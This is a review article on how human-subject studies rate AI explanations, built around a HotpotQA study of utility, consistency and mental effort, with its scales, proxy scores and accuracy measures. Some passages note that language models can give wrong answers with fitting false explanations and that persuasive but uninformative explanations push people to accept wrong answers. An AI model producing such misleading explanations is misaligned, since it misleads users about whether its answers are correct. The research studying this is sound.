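# Explanation Utility, Consistency and Mental Effort: How Human-Subject Studies Define and Measure the Quality of AI Explanations

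## What people are asked when they rate an AI explanation

Explainable AI develops ways of showing people why an AI system gave the output it gave. In this field, an explanation is whatever the system displays beside its answer for that purpose, such as a coloured passage, a few sentences from a source or a paragraph of reasons. One way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask them about it. Researchers can ask how much it helps a person decide whether the answer is correct (its utility), how much it helps the person understand how the model reached the answer (its consistency), and how much mental effort the task took. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) collected all three ratings in one study of question-answering systems.

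### One answer, four explanations

In the task used in that study, a system is given a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles and must answer the question. One question in the dataset, HotpotQA, is "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?" The answer is 900,000 km². To check it, a reader needs one sentence that places Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, in the Kalahari and another that gives the desert's area. The table shows this answer with four kinds of explanation. The supporting facts are based on the dataset, and the other three explanations are illustrations.

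| Form | What a person sees beside the answer |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The article text, with "Ghanzi", "Kalahari" and "900,000 km²" in colour, darker where a word mattered more to the model |
| Supporting facts | Two sentences from the articles: one places Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari, the other gives the desert's extent as 900,000 km² |
| Free text | "Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, and the Kalahari covers 900,000 km²." |
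| Reasoning trace | "First I need the desert. Ghanzi is in the Kalahari. There is also a figure for the size of Ghanzi, but the question is about the desert. The Kalahari covers 900,000 km², so that is the answer." |

The forms differ in where their content comes from. Highlights mark words in the input, with weights that an algorithm calculates from the model. Supporting facts are sentences copied from the source, though they may be irrelevant. Free text is newly written and can include claims that no article contains. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer, and it is usually far longer than the one in the table.

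Users of commercial products seldom see the raw trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a summary of it. A model can also write a post-hoc explanation, a justification produced after the answer. Layout varies too. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models split their traces into labelled steps, with links showing which steps depend on which. So when people rate "the model's reasoning", it matters a good deal which of these texts they saw.

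### From a construct to a question on a form

Utility, understanding and effort are constructs, which means that researchers cannot observe them directly and must infer them from what people answer or do. The question, scale or task used to measure a construct is its operationalisation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, borrows a method from the social sciences for moving from construct to operationalisation. Researchers start with a broad concept and define it explicitly before they build the instrument.

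Researchers often ask people to rate explanations without defining what they should rate. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 128 papers that had tested explanations on people and found many in which participants were asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Each participant then relies on their own definition of "explainable", and the count of yeses combines answers based on different definitions.

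In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) set out to measure how far people feel able to predict what a system will do. They asked 40 crowdworkers what understanding or predicting an AI system meant to them, then wrote 60 candidate statements. They dropped 21 after six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity. Twenty crowdworkers then put the remaining statements into their own words and explained their ratings, which exposed the ambiguous ones. A further round with five people left twelve statements, and ratings from 200 people helped cut these to six. One of the six is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

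The interviews also showed that some participants who described themselves as neutral ticked 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The researchers therefore labelled all seven points, from "strongly disagree" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly agree".

A graded row of answers like this is called an agreement scale, or Likert scale, and it is the usual format for rating explanations. Five and seven points are both common. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used five points for statements such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used seven points and averaged the answers to several statements to score each construct. Many researchers use only one statement per construct, as the 2022 study did for utility and for consistency,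 so they have no second answer to compare with the first. Schuff and colleagues (2026) accept that a single statement may be a good measure, but without further analysis there is no evidence that it is.

A small change in wording can make a question measure a different construct. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which is about detecting fake reviews, uses separate statements for trust ("The explanation increased my trust in the system's decision"), decision support ("The explanation helped me make a better decision") and persuasiveness ("The explanation convinced me more that the review was (not) fake"). A participant whom the system has convinced of a wrong verdict could sincerely agree with all three. Only the second concerns the quality of the decision, and a participant who does not know the right answer cannot check whether it is true.

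### When to ask, and how many systems to show

Researchers can ask for ratings after every answer or once at the end. In the 2022 study, people rated utility and consistency for each answer, but rated mental effort once for the whole system. Bhambri and colleagues also used both approaches. Each participant read five questions with answers and traces, rated every trace, and reported mental demand, effort and frustration after the last one. Rating each answer lets researchers compare the rating with whether that answer was right or how long its explanation was. A single rating at the end keeps the session shorter but reduces it to one number, so one baffling trace among four easy ones may get the same score as five mildly tiring ones.

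The number of systems each person sees also matters. Palod and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the answer alone, or the answer with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation, or arguments for and against. In a within-subjects design, every participant sees every condition. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found this design in around 30% of papers. Within-subjects studies need fewer participants, which helps when they must be specialists. One study in the survey had fourteen medical professionals, and another had five radiologists.

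People who see several systems can compare them, but the first one they see may affect how they rate the others. The between-subjects design avoids this by showing each person only one system, but then participants can't compare systems, so a 4 out of 5 from someone who has read only raw traces may not mean the same as a 4 from someone who has read only summaries.

### Self-report, behaviour and proxy scores

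Ratings of this sort are self-report. Studies can also measure behaviour, such as how accurately people judge or predict, how long they take, and how often they accept the system's output. Palod and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence in the same session. They gave each participant eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with the AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, which measured behaviour, and rated how helpful the explanation was, which was self-report. They earned a bonus of 25 cents for every right judgement. Behavioural measures also need to be separated from one another, because someone who accepts all eight answers has an acceptance rate of 100% but an accuracy of 50%.

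Other studies use a behavioural measure closer to a comprehension test. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants an AI system that scores applicants and asked them, for instance, whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if one feature increased. Participants then rated the statement "this explanation is easy to understand". A person might find a short explanation very easy to understand and still get the direction wrong.

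The 2026 predictability study shows why it is worth having both ratings and measures of performance. In a second experiment, also with 200 people, explanations changed how predictable a text classifier felt to participants but not how well they predicted it. When randomness was added to the classifier, participants predicted it less well, but it did not feel less predictable to them.

A third kind of evidence involves no participants at all. A proxy score is a number that a computer calculates in place of human judgement, most often by comparing the explanation with one that a human annotator chose or wrote. The Ghanzi question makes a good worked example, because one real system answered it correctly and explained it badly. Its explanation included the sentence that places the town in the Kalahari, left out the sentence with the desert's size, and added an irrelevant one about the size of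 Ghanzi. One of its two sentences was right, so its precision is 0.5. It found one of the annotators' two sentences, so its recall is also 0.5. The usual combination of the two, F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.

If the system had kept the sentence about the desert's size and dropped the one about the town, F1 would again be 0.5, but readers could at least see where the figure comes from, which they can't in the first version. Schuff and colleagues also calculated a score that captures this difference, I / (A + O), where A is the number of answers, I the number that appear inside the chosen sentences and O the number that appear outside them. The first version scores 0, and the second scores 1 if the figure appears nowhere else in the articles. So two sensible proxy scores lead to different conclusions about the same pair of explanations.

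Free-text explanations need other proxies. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. An explanation that wrongly placed Ghanzi in the Namib would still score quite well, because it would share most of its words with the reference. For highlights, researchers can delete the marked words and measure how much the model's performance falls, which requires no human reference.

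A widely used classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Schröppel summarises, sorts evaluations by how much they involve people. Functionally grounded evaluation uses only proxy measures. Human-grounded evaluation has lay users do simplified tasks, and application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task.

### Reliability, validity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, and a measure with little of it is reliable. If one person gives the same explanation a 2 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday, the rating is unreliable. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, and a measure without it is valid, meaning that it captures the construct it is named after. If people rate long explanations as more useful merely because they are long, a "utility"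 rating may be repeatable but invalid.

Researchers often report the reliability of a questionnaire with several statements as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. The six predictability statements have an average correlation of 0.804, which gives 4.824 / 5.02, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. This means that people answer the six statements consistently, but it doesn't show what the statements measure.

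To test validity, the researchers built five versions of a fictional classifier of coloured shapes, designed to differ in how predictable they were, and checked whether the scores reflected those differences. The overall effect was large, but scores differed significantly in only six of the ten pairs of versions. The versions in the other four pairs were closer in predictability.

Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of the explanation itself. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. The text classifier in the 2026 study adds up a fixed score for each word, so a display of those scores is faithful by construction. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation. The two Kalahari sentences are plausible, and they would be just as plausible if the system had picked the first figure in square kilometres. A person who sees only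 the explanation therefore cannot rate its faithfulness.

Some questionnaires still use the word "faithfulness". Bhambri and colleagues put two statements under it: that the reasoning had no major gaps, and that it agreed with the facts in the passage. Both are reasonable things to ask, but they are about the text on the screen, and a reader could agree with them whatever the model had done internally.

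### Why ask people at all

Researchers ask people to rate explanations even though people cannot see inside the model and may misjudge what helps them. Schuff and colleagues justified this in 2022 by pointing out that an explanation always has a recipient. A heat map that suits a developer may take an ordinary user more effort than it saves, and a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. A score calculated without considering the reader won't reflect these differences. Effort and the sense of having understood exist only in the person, so researchers have little alternative to asking. Asking also has a practical purpose, because people will not use an explanation they dislike, even one that improves their decisions.

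Few researchers test AI explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, included human tests. That figure is probably too low, since a paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a phrase like "user evaluation". An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. They reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%.

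The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk in which Timo Speith gave a preliminary count of nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies and reports that "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" are often used as synonyms for "explainability". *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) compares eleven surveys and finds both different measures with the same name and different names for the same property. For example, the Dagstuhl report lists "consistency" as another word for stability,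 meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations, which a computer can check. The 2022 rating of the same name records whether a person feels that the explanation helped them understand how the model came to its answer.

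## The study that collected all three ratings

Schuff and colleagues collected ratings of utility, consistency and mental effort to test how well automatic scores match people's opinions of explanations. One public leaderboard ranked question-answering systems by such a score, a version of F1 that combines the answer with the sentences chosen to explain it. A team could move up the board without making its explanations any better for a reader. The study found only a weak match between scores and opinions. The paper came out in 2022 as *How (Not) To Evaluate Explanation Quality*, and the 2023 revision is titled *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*.

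This purpose probably explains why the paper has no long definitions of utility or consistency. Schuff's (2024) dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, covers the same study and lists each measure with a description. For these two, the description is just the statement that participants rated. In effect, the statement used to measure each one also defines it, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

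### Ten real systems and five artificial ones

HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions, and for each one crowdworkers marked the answer and the sentences that support it. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia articles, two that contain the supporting sentences and eight meant to distract the system, as Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) explain in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. The system answers with "yes", "no" or words copied from the articles, and lists the supporting sentences as its explanation.

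The leaderboard's organisers keep the test answers secret, but they gave Schuff and colleagues the systems' outputs. The developers of 24 systems agreed to take part, and the researchers chose ten. Nine ranged from first to 63rd place on the leaderboard, and the tenth had no rank. The leader, FE2H on ALBERT, had an F1 of 84% for its answers and 89% for its supporting sentences. GRN, in 63rd place, had 67% and 84%. So the ranked systems differed more in how well they answered than in how well they picked supporting sentences.

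Because the answer and the explanation are separate outputs, researchers can take one from a good source and the other from a bad one. Schuff and colleagues made five artificial systems in this way, as extreme cases to set beside the real ones. Applied to the Ghanzi question, whose right answer is 900,000 km², they would work as follows:

- **Right answers, right facts.** The participant sees the answer and the sentences that the human annotators marked.
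- **Random answers, right facts.** The two useful sentences about Ghanzi and the Kalahari stay, but the answer is a random piece of the articles with the same number of words as the right one, such as "northern coast".
- **Right answers, random facts.** The answer is 900,000 km², but the sentences come from articles that contain none of the right facts. There are as many of them as the annotators marked.
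- **Random answers, random facts.** Both parts are random.
- **Right answers, all facts.** The answer is 900,000 km², and the explanation is every sentence from all ten articles.

The annotators marked 2.4 sentences per question on average, or 58 words. The system that shows everything displays about 41 sentences, or 924 words.

### What participants saw and answered

The researchers recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had an approval rate above 90% and held the platform's "Master" qualification. The study used two attention checks to filter out people who were not reading. Five people judged each of the fifteen systems, and nobody saw more than one system or took part twice.

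Each participant judged 25 questions drawn at random from a pool of 100 and shown in random order. This let the researchers cover more of the dataset without tiring participants. They also simulated smaller pools and found that the correlations between ratings and proxy scores were already stable with 20 questions.

One screen from the study shows the question "Like cereal, Horilka is made from?" and the system's answer, "distilled from grain". The explanation has two sentences. One says that horilka, a spirit, usually comes from grain but occasionally from potatoes, honey or sugar beets, and the other defines a cereal as a grass grown for its edible grain. Instructions at the top tell participants that they need not search the internet and should use only the system's explanation. This affects what the utility rating means. Outside the study, an explanation is useful if it saves someone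 who doubts the answer from having to look it up, but participants were supposed to rely only on the explanation and what they already knew.

Below the explanation were three statements. The first was "The answer is correct", with two options, incorrect and correct. The second measured utility:

> "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct."

The consistency statement came third:

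> "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer."

Participants rated both on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with no labels on the points in between. The form also recorded how long they spent on each question.

After the last question, participants filled in a short questionnaire about the whole system. Four statements concerned usability, such as "This system is easy to use". One further question asked participants about "the mental effort required to decide if the system's answer is correct".

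This question had nine labelled options, from "very, very low mental effort" through "neither low nor high mental effort" at the midpoint to "very, very high mental effort". It covers only the effort of judging the answer, not the effort of working out how the model reached it, even though participants had just rated 25 explanations on that. It also doesn't mention the explanation, so a high rating could come from a long explanation, a hard question or an answer that was difficult to judge.

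### The ratings

The table gives the mean ratings for the five artificial systems and the range for the ten real ones. The last two columns help to interpret the explanation ratings in the others. The percentages are based on the assumption that the form scored "incorrect" as 1 and "correct" as 2, so a mean of 1.04 means participants accepted 4% of the answers. A note in the 2023 revision gives the scale as 0 to 2, which does not fit a form with two options.

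| System | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Effort (1–9) | Answers judged correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, right facts | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 96% | 41 |
| Random answers, right facts | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4% | 44 |
| Right answers, random facts | 2.4 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 66% | 44 |
| Random answers, random facts | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2% | 49 |
| Right answers, all facts | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 80% | 75 |
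| Ten real systems (range) | 4.8–6.3 | 5.0–6.3 | 4.0–5.8 | 71–90% | 42–118 |

When the answers and facts were both correct, participants rated the explanations highly for utility and consistency. This was the least surprising result. No model had produced the answers or the explanations.

When random answers came with correct facts, utility was 5.4 and consistency was 2.1, a gap of more than three points on a scale only six points wide. Someone who reads that Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, and that the Kalahari covers 900,000 km², can see at once that "northern coast" is wrong, so the explanation helps them decide whether the answer is correct. But nothing in those facts would lead anyone to answer "northern coast", so they don't show how the system got there. The gap is the best evidence in the study that people can treat the two statements as different questions.

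Utility was 5.4 here rather than 6.2, even though the sentences were the same. One possible reason is that some participants took "helps me to decide if the answer is correct" to mean "helps me to see that the answer is correct", which the wording allows, and marked the explanation down for contradicting the answer. Or people may be reluctant to praise any part of a system that gets everything wrong, and each participant in this group saw 25 random answers in a row.

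The first four systems cover every combination of right or random answers with right or random facts, which separates the effects of the two. Replacing random facts with right ones raised mean utility from 2.6 to 5.8, averaged over both kinds of answer. Replacing random answers with right ones raised it by only 0.1, averaged over both kinds of facts. Utility therefore depended almost entirely on the facts in the explanation. Mean consistency was 6.1 when both parts were right and between 2.1 and 2.4 in the other three cases, so right facts raised it only when the answer fitted them. Participants who ignored the model and rated only how well the facts led to the answer would have produced much the same pattern.

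Higher rated utility did not always mean more accurate decisions. Participants rejected 96% of the random answers when they had the right facts and 98% when they had random facts. The right facts raised rated utility by 2.5 points but did not make these decisions more accurate, presumably because people hardly need help to see that "northern coast" is not an area. For right answers, however, the right facts raised acceptance from 66% with random facts to 96%.

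When correct answers came with random facts, participants gave the lowest utility rating in the study (2.4) and by far the highest effort rating (7.8, close to "very high mental effort"). They still accepted two-thirds of these answers, which looked sensible, even though the facts were about something else and the instructions asked them to use only the explanation. One participant, whose system the paper does not name, described a stricter rule: "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." If everyone had followed this rule, they would have accepted hardly any of the answers that came with random facts.

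The task was hard when a believable answer came with random facts and participants had nothing to check it against. The high effort did not come from spending longer on the task, since participants took 44 seconds per question with random facts and 41 seconds with the right ones. When the answers were random as well, the task was easier, with effort at 5.2, probably because people could reject the answers on sight.

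When the explanation contained all the facts, utility was 0.6 lower and consistency 1.1 lower than with the annotators' selection. A reader could still find the two useful sentences among the 41, but couldn't tell from the explanation which sentences affected the system's answer. Participants also accepted only 80% of the right answers, compared with 96% with the annotators' selection. Reading 924 words in 75 seconds would require reading more than 700 words a minute, so most participants must have skimmed, and some probably missed what they needed.

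The effort rating barely changed, rising from 5.6 to 5.8, although the explanation had become about sixteen times as long. Searching a long text for a familiar word may not be very demanding. But each participant saw only one system, so those who searched 41 sentences every time had no two-sentence explanation to compare them with.

Among the real systems, mean ratings for utility and consistency were close. The largest gap was for a system called SAE, which scored 6.3 for utility and 5.8 for consistency. This is roughly what one would expect when most answers are right and most explanations are relevant, because the same two sentences then support the answer and suggest where it came from. If Schuff and colleagues had tested only real systems, these means would have given them little reason to ask both questions. No system, real or artificial, scored much higher on consistency than on utility,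 though one participant described such a case, writing "I see why the model thought it" and then complaining that the explanation contained nothing useful.

The researchers ranked the systems by Pareto efficiency instead of averaging the measures into one score. Under this method, which comes from economics, a system ranks first unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They used six measures: utility, consistency, effort, usability, judged correctness and time. Eight systems shared first rank, including the one that gave random answers with correct facts. Its answers were useless and its usability score was 21 out of 100, but no other system was both as quick and as easy to judge. Its answers took little effort to judge because they were so obviously wrong, yet this still counted in its favour.

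### How much weight the numbers can bear

The effort ratings are the weakest part of the table. Each mean is based on five answers, one per participant, so if one person's answer changes by one point, the mean changes by 0.2, which is the whole difference between the annotators' selection and the display of all the facts. If one person had answered 3 instead of 8, the mean would have fallen by a full point, which is the difference between right and random answers when the facts were right. The mean of 7.8 is more reliable. Its five answers add up to 39 out of a possible 45, compared with 28 for right answers and right facts, and one unusual participant could not account for that whole difference.

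Utility and consistency have 125 ratings per system, but these also come from only five people, and someone who tends to give 7s may do so 25 times. Agreement between raters was low, so a system's rank may depend partly on who rated it. Five of the ten real systems scored slightly higher on utility than the annotators' own sentences, and seven scored lower on effort. The software may have picked better sentences than the annotators did, but it seems more likely that some groups of participants rated more generously than others. The three-point gaps between artificial systems are much harder to explain this way.

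The participants were all experienced crowdworkers in one country. Schuff and colleagues note that they studied only one dataset and could not compare groups of users, such as school pupils and machine-learning experts. The questions were short and factual, and two or three sentences were usually enough to establish the answer, so an explanation can amount to proof. With a medical diagnosis or a forecast, however, a reader may agree with every sentence of the explanation and still not know whether the conclusion is right.

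The systems could also only copy sentences, whereas current language models can write their own explanations. This matters for all three ratings because a model may give a wrong answer and a false explanation that fits it perfectly. None of the five artificial systems imitates this. The closest imitation would pair believable wrong answers with wrong but matching facts, and we can't tell from the ratings in the table how people would have judged those.

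### Where the three questions came from

The utility statement is a slightly revised version of one from a 2020 experiment with HotpotQA, in which Schuff, Adel and Vu asked participants to rate "The given explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" on a five-point scale. They called this measure helpfulness. For the later study, the researchers dropped the word "given", extended the scale to seven points and renamed the measure utility. The 2020 questionnaire had no statement about how the model reached its answer.

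The nearest forerunner of that is a question from Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. They showed 60 students pictures of cats and dogs with the answers of a supposed image classifier. Two-thirds of the students also saw highlighted areas that supposedly explained each answer. The researchers had drawn these areas by hand, either over distinctive features such as ears and snouts or over background and patches of fur. After each picture, students who had seen an explanation rated "How well does the highlighted area explain the computer's answer?" on a five-point scale. The question was mainly meant to make sure they looked at the explanation. Nourani and colleagues treated the ratings as a measure of how meaningful an explanation is to people, and stressed that this is separate from whether the explanation accurately describes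 the model.

The 2019 question is about the link between a highlighted area and a verdict, both shown on the screen, whereas the later consistency statement is about the participant's own understanding. Its phrase "came up with its answer" assumes there was a process to understand. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues cited the 2019 and 2020 studies as the basis for measuring utility and gave no source for consistency, but Schuff's dissertation cites the same two studies beside the consistency statement. Judging by the wording, the 2020 study is the source for utility, and the 2019 study is at most a loose model for consistency.

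The effort question uses a scale from Fred Paas's 1992 study of how to teach statistics, and the researchers added the wording about judging the system's answer.

Schuff also reports an experiment on thought flow, a method in which a question-answering system revises its answer in steps and shows the user each version. The effort question was identical, but the other two were worded differently. Participants rated "I understand how the system came up with its answer" in place of the consistency statement, and "I think the system's answer enables me to give the correct answer" in place of the utility statement. Neither mentions an explanation, which makes sense, since some participants saw only a single answer. But the change affects what a high rating means. Someone who finds a question easy may strongly agree that they understand how the system answered it, even if nothing on the screen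 helped them. To agree with the 2022 consistency statement, they would have to credit the explanation. Similarly, an answer can "enable" someone to answer correctly just by being correct, while participants could also agree with the 2022 utility statement because an explanation exposed a wrong answer.

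## Explanation utility: help in deciding whether an answer is correct

The utility statement in the 2022 study, "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct", covers only the task of telling right answers from wrong ones. It also implies a comparison, because an explanation helps someone only if they would have done worse without it. Participants never saw an answer without an explanation, so they had to imagine how they would have decided without one and then rate the difference.

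Some researchers make the comparison explicit. *Beyond Satisfaction*, in which people learned to choose the best age to claim Social Security, included the statement "Without the agent's explanations, the scenarios would have been tougher". Only people who had received explanations could respond to it, so they, too, were comparing their experience with one they had not had.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real baseline in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess claims with an AI system that displayed a verdict and its certainty. For a third of the participants, the "explanation" only repeated the verdict and certainty in a sentence, for instance that the system judged the claim false with 31% certainty. These participants rated its usefulness at 4.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for people who read reasons for the verdict. An explanation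 can therefore get a score that looks like moderate approval even when it adds nothing to what is already on the screen.

An explanation that "helps" might make someone's decision more accurate, or only quicker or more confident. In the same study, 83% of the group without reasons opened all the source documents, compared with 55% to 57% of the groups given reasons. The reasons may therefore have saved some people reading without changing their decisions, and those people could truthfully say that the explanation helped.

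### Similar questions about different things

Researchers still use the eight-statement Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes all eight statements with slight changes. It replaces "useful to my goals" with "useful for the intended goals", so a participant can now answer on someone else's behalf. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) gave 15 people a separate trust questionnaire and seven of the eight statements, leaving out the one about when to trust the tool, which is the closest of the eight to utility.

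| Wording | Source | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" | Schuff and colleagues | Help with one answer |
| How useful the explanation was to the decision | Warren and colleagues | Help in choosing whether to use one verdict |
| Whether explanations were "helpful in determining how reliable the system was" | Warren and colleagues | Help in assessing the whole system |
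| "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool | *Metrics for Explainable AI* | Help in deciding when to rely on a tool |
| "useful to my goals" | *Metrics for Explainable AI* | Help with whatever the person wants to do |
| "satisfying" | *Metrics for Explainable AI* | Contentment with the explanation |
| "I can count on it to be correct all the time" | Sunny | Trust in the tool |

The two questions from Warren and colleagues are the easiest to confuse with the utility statement. The one about reliability concerns the system as a whole. Someone may learn that a system is right about 70% of the time without learning whether a particular answer is correct. The other question concerns a single case, but participants chose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true or false, but changed this when people in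 early trials read the evidence and ignored the AI. A cautious person can think a verdict is probably right and still want more research, so an explanation that is useful for this decision may not settle whether the answer is correct.

Usefulness for one's goals is broader than utility. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, and they can learn that from an explanation that doesn't show whether the rejection was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses "utility" in this broader sense, to mean help with any intended goal, and gives more accurate decisions as one example. General helpfulness is vaguer because it leaves the goal unstated. Satisfaction is different again, since a person can be satisfied with an explanation without using it to make a decision.

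Trust and utility can move in opposite directions. If an explanation reveals that a system has misread its source, a sensible reader trusts the system less but can better judge whether the answer is correct. Sunny's participants used two loan-approval systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Anyone who strongly agreed that they could count on either system to be correct all the time was mistaken, however good the explanations were.

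A persuasive explanation moves people towards the system's answer, whereas a useful one moves them towards it when it is right and away from it when it is wrong. Text quality differs from both because a judge can assess it without making a decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) generated explanations of energy forecasts with a method that had already scored above 4 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. It then tested whether the explanations improved accuracy on five tasks and found no improvement. Language models stood in for human readers throughout, so the result is not evidence about people, but the study shows how to measure text quality and utility separately.

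### Hard cases

Suppose a system answers the question about the desert around Ghanzi with the size of Ghanzi, and cites the sentence about Ghanzi's size as its explanation. This is a bad argument for the answer, because the question was about the desert. But a reader can immediately see the mix-up and reject the answer, so on a literal reading of utility, the explanation deserves a high rating. One of Warren and colleagues' participants described this kind of help: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

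The 2022 ratings for random answers with the right facts suggest that some people may not read the statement so literally. In the fact-checking study, usefulness ratings averaged 5.3 when the system was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. People may have marked explanations down for supporting wrong answers, although the explanations may also have been less helpful in those cases.

The opposite problem occurs when a fluent explanation convinces a reader that a wrong answer is correct, because the reader can then sincerely choose 7. Rated utility (the person's own report) is high, while actual utility (the measured improvement in judgement) is negative. Palod and colleagues call explanations "persuasive but not informative" when they make people accept more answers whether or not those answers are correct.

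The statement is worded "helps me", so someone who already knows the answer, such as a geographer who knows the size of the Kalahari, should strongly disagree with it, even if the explanation would convince other readers. Some experts will do that, but others will rate how much the explanation would help a beginner. To deal with this, Palod and colleagues asked about familiarity before showing each AI answer, and participants who said they knew the solution had to write it down first. Warren and colleagues asked after the task, and people reported full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims. Asking first seems safer, because someone who has just read the evidence may overestimate what they knew beforehand.

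The last difficulty is that some readers cannot check the facts. Palod and colleagues deliberately created this situation by giving problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges to high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems. They reasoned that people who can verify an answer themselves may ignore the explanation, which would make comparing explanations pointless. Readers who cannot verify the answer can still look for contradictions and missing steps. But if the explanation starts from a false formula and proceeds sensibly, they have no way to detect the error, and their utility rating mostly reflects how convinced they feel.

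Participants in the 2022 study were better placed to judge whether an answer was correct, since their explanations consisted of sentences copied from Wikipedia. Participants in the fact-checking study could open the source documents, and 64% opened both for every claim. The same utility rating may therefore reflect actual checking in one study but only an impression of plausibility in another.

### Measuring actual utility

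To measure actual utility, researchers need people's decisions with and without explanations, and they need to know which answers were correct. The basic quantity is discrimination:

discrimination = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

Someone who accepts every answer, or rejects every answer, has a discrimination of zero. Someone who judges every answer correctly has a discrimination of 100 percentage points. Actual utility is the discrimination people achieve with explanations minus the discrimination they achieve without them. It is negative when explanations make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

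Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, looks like a simpler measure, but it depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of answers that are correct, H the share of correct answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

Imagine that without explanations people accept 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that with explanations they accept 90% and 70%.

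| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy when 50% of answers are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when 80% of answers are correct | 66% | 78% |
| Accuracy when 20% of answers are correct | 54% | 42% |

The explanations have made people 20 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. When half the answers are correct, overall accuracy doesn't change, because the extra right decisions and the extra wrong ones cancel out. When 80% are correct, accuracy rises by 12 points, and reporting only that figure would make the explanations seem very useful. If 80% of the answers were wrong, the same explanations would lower accuracy by 12 points.

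Users of the mostly correct system do make more right decisions with explanations, 78% instead of 66%. But a notice that the system is usually right could have had the same effect, and a person who accepted every answer without reading anything would reach 80%. The value of the improvement also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 100 answers, 80 of them correct, people with explanations accept 16 more correct answers and 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it might with a drug dose, the explanations leave people worse off.

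Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for a related reason. If a system is nearly always right, people who trust it blindly are nearly always right too, and every kind of explanation looks good. Even on this balanced set, groups with the same accuracy accepted answers at different rates. People who read raw reasoning traces and people who read arguments for and against each answer both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, but those who read the traces accepted more of the correct answers (76.0% versus 67.7%) and, by implication, more of the wrong ones (about 55% versus 47%).

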